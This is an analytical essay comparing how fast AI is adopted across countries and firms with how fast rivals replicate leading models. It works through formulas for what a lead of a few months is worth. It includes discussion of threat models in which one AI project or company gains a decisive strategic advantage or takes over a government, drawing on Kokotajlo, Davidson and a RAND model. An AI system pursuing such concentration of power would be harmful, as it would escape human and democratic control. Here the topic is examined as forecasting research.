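| Adoption lag | 41 years, the average for 31 technologies (Fink and colleagues) | More than 10 years, for all major firms in four industries (Mansfield) |
| Replication lag | Less than 6 months, for China behind the United States (Microsoft) | About 7 weeks, the median time an AI model spent at the top of the ECI (Epoch AI) |

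The longest lag in the table, 41 years, is about 300 times the shortest. Most of this difference appears to come from whether the lag is for adoption or replication. The adoption lag is about 80 times the replication lag for countries and about 75 times for firms, while the country lag is only about four times the firm lag for both adoption and replication. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between adoption and replication accounts for about three-quarters of the gap, and the difference between countries and firms accounts for about a quarter.

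The rows also cover different technologies, so this split is too simple. The adoption figures include inventions as old as the steamship, while the replication figures cover only AI. In Mansfield's studies, where both figures are for American firms in the twentieth century, the adoption lag was only about twice the replication lag. Much of the 80-fold difference must therefore come from AI moving faster than older technologies. The figures are also different kinds of statistic. For example, Mansfield's ten years is the time until the last major firm adopted, which is longer than an average would be.

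When all four cells cover generative AI, the pattern changes. For countries, the adoption lag is a matter of days, while the replication lag is months even for China. For firms, the median American firm's adoption lag is at least 43 months, about 20 times the median replication lag of about nine weeks. Moving from countries to firms shortens the replication lag because the leading firms are in the same country. It lengthens the adoption lag because a country counts as an adopter once it has one user, while the median lag for firms lasts until half of them have adopted.

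For generative AI, no fixed share of the difference comes from the quantity measured (adoption or replication) or from the unit (country or firm), because the effect of each depends on the other. Both effects also depend on whether the leader sells its technology. OpenAI sold access to GPT-5 as soon as it released the model, so other countries could use it at once, but they took months to match it. No state sold atomic bombs, so the Soviet Union had to build its own, and its adoption and replication lags were both four years.

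## What a lead of a few months is worth when progress speeds up

The value of a lead depends on how much the leader improves during it, as well as on its length. A four-month lead in AI could therefore be significant, even though it is much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union needed to build its own atomic bomb.

The rule that turned a one-year lag in printing into a gap of about 3 percent applies to AI as well. It needs a scale on which one model can be twice as capable as another, such as the length of task a model can complete. If the leader's capability x_L doubles every d months, and the follower's capability x_F repeats the same path L months later, then

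x_L(t) / x_F(t) = x_L(t) / x_L(t − L) = 2^(L/d)

The exponent L/d is the number of times the leader's capability doubles during the lag. The table gives the ratio for lags of four and seven months, roughly the range of current estimates for open-weight models.

| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 |
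| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

If the follower's best model can complete tasks that take a person an hour, a ratio of 2 means that the leader's model can complete two-hour tasks, and a ratio of 128 means that it can complete tasks that take more than three working weeks. A lag of about seven months could produce either ratio, depending on how quickly task length doubles. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, the follower would have to cut its lag from four months to one to keep the ratio at 2.

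These ratios depend on the scale. On the ECI, which rises fairly steadily by about 14 points a year, a constant four-month lag is a constant gap of about 5 points. Neither scale measures how much the lead is worth in money or military power.

### Growth that accelerates

Many arguments about takeoff assume that AI will speed up AI research, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple curve with this property is

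x(t) = K / (T − t)

where K is a constant and T is the date at which the formula gives an infinite value. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. With 16 months left, the level is K/16. It reaches K/8 eight months later and K/4 four months after that.

If the follower is on the same curve L months behind, the ratio is

x_L(t) / x_F(t) = (T − t + L) / (T − t) = 1 + L / (T − t)

| Time left before T | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
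|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 5 | 8 |
| 1 week | about 17 | about 29 |

A year before T, the leader is a third more capable than a follower with a four-month lag. Eleven months later it is five times as capable, although the lag is still four months. The gap grows more slowly than the leader's latest doubling time would suggest. Four months before T, the leader's next doubling takes two months, so 2^(L/d) with L = 4 and d = 2 would give a ratio of 4. The true ratio is 2, because progress was slower during the four months that separate the two developers.

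No real quantity becomes infinite, so something must end the acceleration before T. Suppose it ends one month before T, when the leader is at level K and the follower is at a fifth of K. The follower is still on the same path, so it reaches K four months later. With a constant lag, the leader therefore has at most four months to use its fivefold advantage, unless it can slow the follower down. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to do something in that time that the follower could not later undo.

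### Whether the lag stays constant

Both formulas hold the lag fixed while everything else speeds up. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the follower spends the lag doing. Suppose that copying an advance takes h months of steps that run at human speed, plus w months of work that AI can speed up by a factor of m:

L = h + w/m

Some of the ways knowledge spreads between companies run at human speed today. A researcher who changes employers has to serve a notice period and learn the new company's systems. A company reviews a paper before publishing it, and engineers need time to take apart a rival's product and understand it. Writing code and running tests are easier to speed up.

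Suppose AI speeds up the leader's research by a factor of m, so that its doubling time is 4/m months, and copying initially takes four months. The ratio between leader and follower is then as follows.

| Speed-up (m) | All copying at human speed | One month at human speed, three sped up | All copying sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.5 | 2 |

If AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up discovery, acceleration does not favour the leader. But if copying also involves even one month of unavoidable human delay, acceleration does favour the leader, who completes more and more doublings in that month as progress speeds up.

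The table uses the same speed-up for both developers, which favors the follower, because a follower with weaker AI would get less help from it. If the leader works 10 times faster and the follower only 4 times faster, the middle case has a lag of 1.75 months and a ratio of about 21 instead of 9.5.

Computing power can also set the pace of progress, and then the result depends on whether developers share their methods. Suppose capability is proportional to computing power multiplied by the quality of the methods, everyone has the same methods, and the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power. The leader is then four times as capable, which is two doublings, and stays so unless somebody builds or loses data centres. The follower's lag still shrinks as progress speeds up, from eight months when capability doubles every four months to two months when it doubles every month.

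If the follower has to find the methods itself, and a quarter of the computing power means experiments at a quarter of the speed, it falls further and further behind. It needs 16 months to reach what the leader reached in four, a lag of 12 months, and the lag is longer for later advances. At present followers seem closer to the case of shared methods, since Moonshot matched a leading model of the previous year with what was probably a small fraction of the computing power. If a leader stopped publishing and stopped selling access to its best models, followers would have to find more of the methods themselves.

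### Kokotajlo's 30-year lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) tried to estimate how long a lead one AI project would need to dominate the world. He was answering people who thought no project could do this if progress were gradual, because others would always be close behind. They often cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted that picture and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

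He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade, and he thought that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress ran 10 times faster, 30 years of progress would take 3 years. At 100 times faster, it would take 0.3 years, or less than four months.

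The historical claim is plausible but rests on a handful of examples, and Kokotajlo said he was no historian. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the industry of the time could not have supplied it. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe first. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States failed politically even though its opponents were armed largely with weapons from the 1980s.

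Extending the argument from states to AI projects is harder to defend. A state that is 30 years ahead has better ships, aircraft, steel and medicine, and an army and a tax base to make use of them. An AI project that is equally far ahead has better software, but must turn it into power through factories and institutions that mostly belong to other people. Projects are also much smaller. A state with an eighth of the world's output needs three doublings to match the whole, while a project that spends $1 billion a year, about a hundred-thousandth of world output, needs about 17.

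Kokotajlo replied that output is a poor guide to who can take over. He gave the example of Hernán Cortés, who had less than a hundred-thousandth of Mexico's income and population when he landed but ruled the country three years later. Cortés relied on many thousands of indigenous allies, which suggests that a small group can win by gaining control of other people's strength. Kokotajlo later said he had something like this in mind. He pictured a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, and did not expect the company to fight it. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen faster as progress accelerated. He did not think the same of a company, because to have more computing power than everyone else, it would already need to account for a large share of the world's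 spending.

Whether current leads are close to the threshold also depends on whether we compare states or projects. The typical lag between leading AI firms is about nine weeks, which is shorter than even 0.3 years. China lags the United States by six or seven months, which is longer than 0.3 years but would equal 30 years of industrial progress only if progress ran at least 50 times faster.

#### How the lead was supposed to last

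A lead also has to last until the leader can use it. Kokotajlo imagined projects that either publish their discoveries or keep them secret. Each project can use its own secrets and everything public. The leader has the most secrets, so it can stay ahead of every rival even if it discovers less than the rest of the world combined.

He thought that leaks and spying would speed up only a little, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, for example, the Soviet Union lagged by four years. He also thought that investors would fund a secretive project for years, as Google's parent company had funded DeepMind through large losses. Christiano disagreed, arguing that a project that refused to sell its technology would have less money for computing power than rivals that sold theirs, and would soon fall behind in a fast-growing economy.

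In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks cut the lead to six months. He compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, which is inconsistent with his assumption that progress would be 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and it reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

#### The flaw

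A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake in it. He had treated a lead measured in secret ideas as a lead measured in time. When everyone discovers things 10 times faster, a project needs 10 times as many secret ideas to be three years ahead.

He explained this with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the lag stays constant in the same way, as in the formulas above. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

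Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. In a normal year, 90 new ideas become public, the leader finds 10 more, and its rival finds 8 more. Both keep their own finds secret. The leader starts with 98 ideas that the rival lacks, which is a one-year lead because the rival gains 98 ideas a year. Then all three rates rise tenfold. After a year at the faster pace, the leader is 118 ideas ahead, but the rival now gains 980 ideas a year, so the lead is only about six weeks.

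Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century. He still believed a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if a project could keep it. He also thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably succeed, since much less of its progress would come from advances shared with its competitors.

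A reader asked whether power might depend on the number of secret ideas rather than on time, in which case the shrinking lead would matter less. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and admitted that his model was rough. By his scaling rule, a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, but his correction is that faster progress also shortens the lead. If the two effects are equally strong, acceleration doesn't change the leader's chances, as in the last column of the copying table.

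### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A small lead could also become decisive through economic growth. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost everything without attacking anyone. He assumes a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do, including physical work through robots. Countries could then invest their output in making more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to invest. He expects this loop to make growth rates rise over time, although he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

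Each country's output in his basic model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant that all countries share. This is the accelerating curve from earlier with K = 1/k and T = 1/(kY₀), so a larger country simply has an earlier T. Take k = 0.01, a country that starts with an output of 2 and another that starts with 1. The larger country's T is 50 years away and the smaller one's is 100, so the smaller country repeats the larger one's path exactly 50 years later. The ratio between them is 2 at the start, 6 after 40 years and 51 after 49 years. A difference in size has turned into a constant lag, and the lag produces the growing gap.

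Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow together as one bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader would need more than half of world output to avoid this. He thinks the United States could reach about 70 percent if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. A 25 percent share cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 25:75 to 200:75, would give a share of 73 percent, close to his figure.

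The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries can copy technology the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing techniques. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a single published graph made such systems much easier for others to reproduce. Competing American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because AI is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, German factories would build advanced robots under the direction of American AI. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian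 countries behind.

Davidson also considers the case of a single company, which he thinks is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and would have to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owns, about $400 trillion, before a rival caught up. With a nine-month lead, a company that started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month would end with $512 trillion. But Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion. Reaching $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings, so at that speed the lead would have to last almost nine years. He has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves its own software very quickly.

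#### The dispute over copying speed

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that copying would hardly matter. If China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, he argued, American engineers would still take about as long as they do now to take apart a Chinese product and learn to make it. He added that spying would decline because few or no humans would know the important secrets once AI systems did the research.

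Davidson could not see why copying would speed up less than invention, since copying a product also means designing it, only with more clues, and AI could do both. But Kokotajlo had been imagining followers who were human engineers without comparable AI, while Davidson assumed that both sides had extremely capable AI. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost 100-fold in the case Davidson had in mind.

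The remaining question was how good a follower's AI would be if it were six months behind. Kokotajlo cited *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote. In it, when AI speeds up the leader's algorithmic progress 100-fold, the AI of a project six months behind is not yet as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that on such a path, a six-month lead would give the leader about a million times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the follower. By the formula 2^(L/d), this implies a doubling time of about nine days. Davidson agreed that a follower might then copy too slowly to catch up.

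He still saw ways for it to recover. Rapid software progress might run out years before the factories and robots were finished, giving followers time to obtain AI of about the same quality. Competing American developers might sell German companies access to the leader's own models. A company like ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, could refuse a bad deal and wait six months for the next developer. Kokotajlo expected the leader to buy such companies, hack them or work around them. He thought that a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow everyone else if the rest of the world did not attack or blockade it.

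His 2025 position can be consistent with his earlier correction only if the leader's progress comes mostly from its own secret work. The correction applies when most new ideas are public, which would no longer be true for a company whose AI does far more research than everyone else's. Davidson's case depends on the leader continuing to sell its technology, as AI companies do today. A follower's lag would therefore depend heavily on the leader's commercial decisions, as well as on how fast others can copy.

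### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing blocs and asks when a temporary lead grows by itself. The model tracks three gaps between leader and follower, each measured as a difference in logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gap Δx is in the quality of AI technology, Δz in how widely each bloc has deployed AI, and Δh in the hardware available to run it. Each changes over time as follows:

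d(Δx)/dt = φ + λ_x Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λ_z Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λ_h Δh

The income gap, Δy, equals Δx + Δz if investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. The table lists the other parameters and the ranges Sytsma tried.

| Parameter | What it controls | Range |
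|---|---|---|
| λ_x | How fast the technology gap closes (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
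| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and both Δx and Δz are 0.5. Let λ_x and λ_z be −0.2. If β and ρ are 0.1, the technology gap changes by −0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 a year, so it shrinks. If β and ρ are 0.9, it changes by −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35 a year and keeps growing. In general, when both gaps would close if left alone, they grow anyway if

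βρ > λ_x λ_z

Sytsma says that a leader in this position has a decisive economic advantage. The leader needs only a strong enough loop in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use, not AI that improves itself. When hardware is scarce, a similar loop can form as the leader spends its extra income on more hardware. Slow investment only delays the widening of the income gap.

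Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, each covering 20 years. The gaps closed in about 21 percent of them. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's by year 20. In the other 28 percent, the system was unstable, but the leader's income at year 20 averaged about 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma does not present these shares of parameter draws as probabilities.

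The length of the head start hardly affected whether the gaps closed. They closed in 20 percent of runs with a three-month head start and fast investment, and in 22 percent with a 24-month head start. A longer head start mainly made the divergence more extreme, raising the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap from 46 to 62 percent. In this model, a lead of a few months is worth almost nothing if the feedback is weak but can be worth a great deal if it is strong.

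The large share of divergent runs comes mostly from the range chosen for λ_x, −0.30 to 0.50. Any positive λ_x makes the system unstable, and five-eighths of that range is positive. Among the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive λ_x. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 draws with a negative λ_x reached that gap.

Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on an estimate that AI software progress doubles effective computing power about every six months. If automated research made this four times faster for the leader alone, half of the progress counted towards technology quality and a quarter of the advantage survived copying, the gap would grow by about 0.53 a year. The quarter is an assumption, and Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how much of the advantage would survive. If followers copied everything quickly, both that share and the limit would be close to zero. The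 calculation also treats the yearly growth of the gap as λ_x, the coefficient that multiplies the gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good.

Sytsma took the rates at which gaps close from older technologies. The rate for technology comes from how fast research loses its commercial value, about 15 percent a year, and the rate for deployment comes from the spread of smartphones. Even the fastest technology rate, −0.30, takes 2.3 years to close half of a gap, which is slow for an industry where followers match a given model within months. If half of a technology gap closed every six months instead, λ_x would be about −1.4. With the fastest deployment rate, the loop would then require βρ to exceed 0.5, compared with 0.11 when λ_x is −0.30. If β and ρ are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, βρ exceeds the threshold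 in about 15 percent of cases instead of 65 percent.

Other assumptions favour divergence. In the model, falling further behind never makes a follower copy faster. Sytsma notes that if it did, some cases of endless divergence would become very large but limited gaps. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that every system works as its operators intend, and it leaves out alliances and wars.

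Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A package that restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its hardware expansion prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6 percent of the runs with it. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented a 100-fold gap in 15 percent of the runs without self-improving AI and under 1 percent of the others. With self-improving AI, the strongest version of the chip package worked about 25 percent of the time if the follower acted early, but its success rate fell quickly the longer the follower waited.

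## What goes wrong when an adoption lag is used to forecast a race

Sytsma's model has separate rates for closing the technology gap and the deployment gap. A forecaster who reasons in words instead of equations could easily merge the two, because people use "diffusion" for both.

### Two faulty inferences

An argument from slow adoption to slow rivals might look like this:

1. Technologies take decades to diffuse.
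2. AI is a technology.
3. Therefore, AI will take decades to diffuse.
4. Therefore, rivals will need decades to match the leading AI developer.

The evidence for line 1 is the 45-year average adoption lag, so "diffuse" there means that people in more places use the technology. Line 4 follows from line 3 only if "diffuse" means that more developers can build the technology. This shift in meaning is called equivocation.

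Line 3 is doubtful even if the meaning stays the same, since ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. Even if line 3 were corrected, line 4 would need another premise, such as that rivals match a leader at about the time the average country starts using its product. There are historical counterexamples in both directions. Japan ran imported locomotives for 21 years before the Kobe works built one, while Columbia Data Products copied IBM's PC about five years before the average country had adopted the personal computer.

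The reverse argument starts from fast rivals:

1. Rival developers match the best AI models within months.
2. Therefore, advanced AI diffuses within months.
3. A technology changes the economy once it has diffused.
4. Therefore, AI will change the economy within months.

In line 2, "diffuse" means that several laboratories can build the technology, and in line 3 it means that firms across the economy use it. Competition between laboratories may lower the price a hospital pays, but the hospital still has to do the work of adopting AI. Leading AI firms have recently matched one another in about nine weeks, yet only 22 percent of American firms reported using AI in July 2026.

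Probably nobody would defend either argument after writing it out like this, but a forecaster who takes a figure from the wrong literature may never do so.

Some published arguments come close to the first inference. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that "diffusion occurs at human (and societal) timescales, not at the speed of tech development". They conclude that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety. Slow adoption is a good reason for most businesses not to react at once, but a much weaker one for a government worried about foreign rivals, because it would want to know how soon they could build the same system. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that rivals would be slow to build it, so they don't commit the fallacy.

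An argument can use both lags without confusing them. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, which summarises an essay co-written with Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, predicts that the West's lead in AI models will not last, because researchers publish their methods, change employers and sometimes steal. It also warns that adoption could take decades, as it did for electricity, unless policymakers speed it up. It gives separate evidence for rapid catch-up by rivals and for slow adoption across the economy.

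The word "race" is also ambiguous. Asia Times describes the deeper contest between the United States and China as one over who can put AI to use throughout the economy, and warns that America could win on speculative breakthroughs but fall behind in practical application. An adoption lag is the right input for forecasting that contest, but not for forecasting a race to build the most capable model, which is what most writers on takeoff mean.

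Policymakers also use "diffusion" to mean the spread of American products. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" limited the access of countries around the world to American technology, according to The Wire China. Such limits could lengthen both lags, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips has less computing power to run AI and to train it.

### How large the error is

Adoption lags are useful for explaining incomes. Comin and Hobijn asked how much poorer a country would be than the United States if the only difference between them was how late it adopted technologies. In the long run, their model gives

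ln(yᵢ / y_US) = (g / (1 − α)) × (D_US − Dᵢ)

where y is income per head, D is the average adoption lag and g is the growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. They used g = 0.014, the American rate since the Second World War, and α = 0.3 for the importance of capital in production. Each extra year of lag therefore lowers income by 0.014/0.7 = 0.02 log points, or about 2 percent. The loss is larger than the 1.4 percent fall in productivity because a less productive country also accumulates less capital.

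A country that adopts technologies 45 years later than the United States would have e^(−0.9), or about 41 percent, of American income. The average country is not that far behind, because the United States has adoption lags of its own. A country four months behind would have 99.3 percent.

Across 123 countries, the formula accounts for about a quarter of the differences in income, and for a much larger share among rich industrialised countries. The growth of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan fits the same pattern. They often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries, and their income per head grew by around 6 percent a year from 1960 to 1995. Growth may also have made new technology easier for them to afford, so the lags may not have caused all of the growth.

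Using the same 45 years as the lag in a race between AI developers gives an absurd result. If the leader's capability doubles every four months, a 45-year lead is 135 doublings, making the leader about 4 × 10⁴⁰ times as capable as the follower. If the follower's models could complete tasks that take a person one second, the leader's could complete tasks that take a person about 10²³ times the age of the universe. With a four-month replication lag, the leader would be one doubling ahead, and its models could complete two-second tasks.

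The error is much larger in a race because AI capability grows much faster than income. A year of lag puts a country 0.02 log points behind in income. If capability doubles every four months, a year of lag puts an AI developer three doublings behind, or about 2.1 log points, which is roughly 100 times as much. Using a more recent adoption lag does not solve the problem, as the table shows for the same doubling time.

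| Lag used | Length | Doublings | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adoption lag (Comin and Hobijn) | 45 years | 135 | about 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Adoption lag for digital technologies (Fink and colleagues) | 10 years | 30 | about 1 billion |
| Adoption lag for 4G (Fink and colleagues) | 2 years | 6 | 64 |
| Adoption lag for ChatGPT (WIPO) | days | almost 0 | about 1 |
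| Replication lag for open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 1 | 2 |

The replication lag falls between the adoption lags for ChatGPT and 4G, so a forecaster who used an adoption lag could get close to the right answer by luck. But one who used ChatGPT's would wrongly conclude that rivals match the leader immediately.

A ratio of 10⁴⁰ is obviously implausible, but the same mistake is harder to notice when the conclusion is in words, such as "the leader will have decades to decide how to use its technology". A government that believed this might not hurry to fix software weaknesses that a new model could exploit. AISI's tests suggest that open-weight models match a new model's hacking ability in four to seven months.

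### Catch-up growth after AI

The reverse error, using a replication lag to forecast incomes, is easiest to see in a model built for adoption lags. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) estimates how far poor countries would fall behind if AI sped up growth in rich ones. It is the technical note for *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries. Latham-Proença uses "frontier" for the economies that automate production first, not for the most capable AI models, which makes the two kinds of lag easier to confuse.

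The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, and a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. As AI improves, machine costs fall and firms automate harder tasks. Poor countries automate each task later because their labour is cheap, and because high interest rates, unreliable electricity and a shortage of engineers make machines more expensive to run. If machine costs halve every h years, the delay is

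D = h × log₂(R)

where R is how many times less favourable the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poor country. With R = 10 and h = 3, the delay is about ten years.

Coefficient Giving uses the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. If the robot's cost halves every three years, it becomes cheaper than a worker about five halvings, or 15 years, later in Lilongwe than in Seattle. The true delay could be shorter, because low-paid workers often have poorer equipment and get less done, so the cost per finished task differs by less than the wage.

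The delay turns into a gap in income. Let b(t) be the extra growth that AI gives an economy t years after the leading countries begin to automate. If y₀ is the income a poor country would have with no delay and y_D is its income with a delay of D years, then

ln(y₀ / y_D) = the total of b over the last D years

Once both paths receive the full growth boost B, the ratio settles at e^(BD). In the central scenario, annual growth in the leading economies rises from 2 to 18 percent over 15 years, so B is 0.16. With a delay D of ten years, the ratio is e^1.6, or almost 5. Latham-Proença compares this to cyclists spreading out as they ride downhill, much like Kokotajlo's cars on the motorway.

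The table shows the final ratio for different delays. The columns show the share of today's human work that machines eventually take over, which determines the size of the boost.

| Delay | Half automated | Three-quarters automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 5 years | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 20 years | 3.1 | 7.5 | 25 |

A forecaster who put the four-month replication lag into this model would conclude that late adoption makes poor countries about 5 percent poorer than they could have been. With the ten-year delay, the figure is about 80 percent.

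Choosing an adoption lag is not enough to get the right answer. With the 45-year average, the ratio under full automation would eventually exceed 1,300. Latham-Proença avoids this by adjusting the historical figures in two ways. Comin and Mestieri count from a technology's invention, but rich countries adopt late too, so the model needs only the difference between slow and fast adopters. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of their estimates is six years for the internet and personal computers, and eight for mobile phones. He then adds a few years because poor countries use a technology less intensively after it arrives, and settles on ten. He admits that this is a rough fix, since a lag can't represent a country that never uses a technology as intensively as the leaders.

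He also does not assume that the economy changes as fast as AI models improve. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, but his transition takes 15 years. He allows a few years for research and software, and roughly a decade to build factories, power supplies and logistics and to change regulations and organisations.

The results depend on AI automating most physical work as well as office work, and the 18 percent growth rate comes from another theoretical model. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth. If it added half a point, a ten-year delay would make poor countries about 5 percent poorer, so the adoption lag matters far more if growth accelerates.

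Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, thought the model was too optimistic about poor countries because many of them never completed the adoption curve that the leaders had followed. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Latham-Proença agreed that his own assumption was probably too generous. But AI might shorten the delay by making up for missing engineers, and very large returns could lead countries to adopt it sooner than they adopted tractors or telephones. Latham-Proença hopes this will happen but doubts that these effects would outweigh cheap labour and expensive machines.

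### Adoption and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses adoption to explain which countries become great powers. In ECIPE's podcast *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he defines diffusion as the spread of a technology across a population of users and agrees with the host that this means widespread adoption. His theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and AI, which almost every industry can use. He argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its own economy, which need not be the country that invents the most.

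His clearest example is the period from 1870 to 1913. Germany dominated the chemical industry, and the United States sent its best students to German universities. But American universities such as MIT turned chemical engineering into a standard discipline, whose graduates took its methods into food preservation, petroleum and other industries. The United States overtook Britain in productivity, but Germany never did.

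Electricity shows why adoption takes so long. Factories originally used one steam engine to drive all their machines through shafts and belts. At first they replaced the engine with electric motors that each drove a group of machines. The larger gains came only after factories gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around this. Electricity took about four decades to raise productivity across the American economy.

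Ding dates the current wave of AI from 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and does not expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts fastest. He thinks the United States is well placed because 159 of its universities meet a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 29 in China. He calls this winning the AI race, "at least how I conceptualise it", but the race he describes takes decades and does not end when a country reaches the frontier.

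An adoption lag suits Ding's question because he claims that countries gain economic leadership first and turn it into military and political influence later. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since the United States gained enormous military power in 1945 from a technology that had hardly any users. An AI system that could break into an enemy's computer networks might also give a country military power before it is widely used. Ding's three historical cases are also too few to establish a rule, especially for a technology that could help with its own adoption.

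He also cites a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that the two delays were moving in opposite directions. New techniques were reaching leading firms in different countries faster than before, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their economies was growing. If AI follows the same pattern, the leading laboratories in several countries could be nearly level while most firms in all of them fall further behind.

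The replication lag is a better guide than the adoption lag to the race to build the most capable model. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if American laboratories achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably be well placed to follow closely. It argues that the United States might then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage was immediately decisive.

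### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a "normal technology" is the best-known argument for slow adoption. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". A company has to build a product around a new capability, redesign its work and satisfy regulators, and each step limits how quickly AI can affect jobs.

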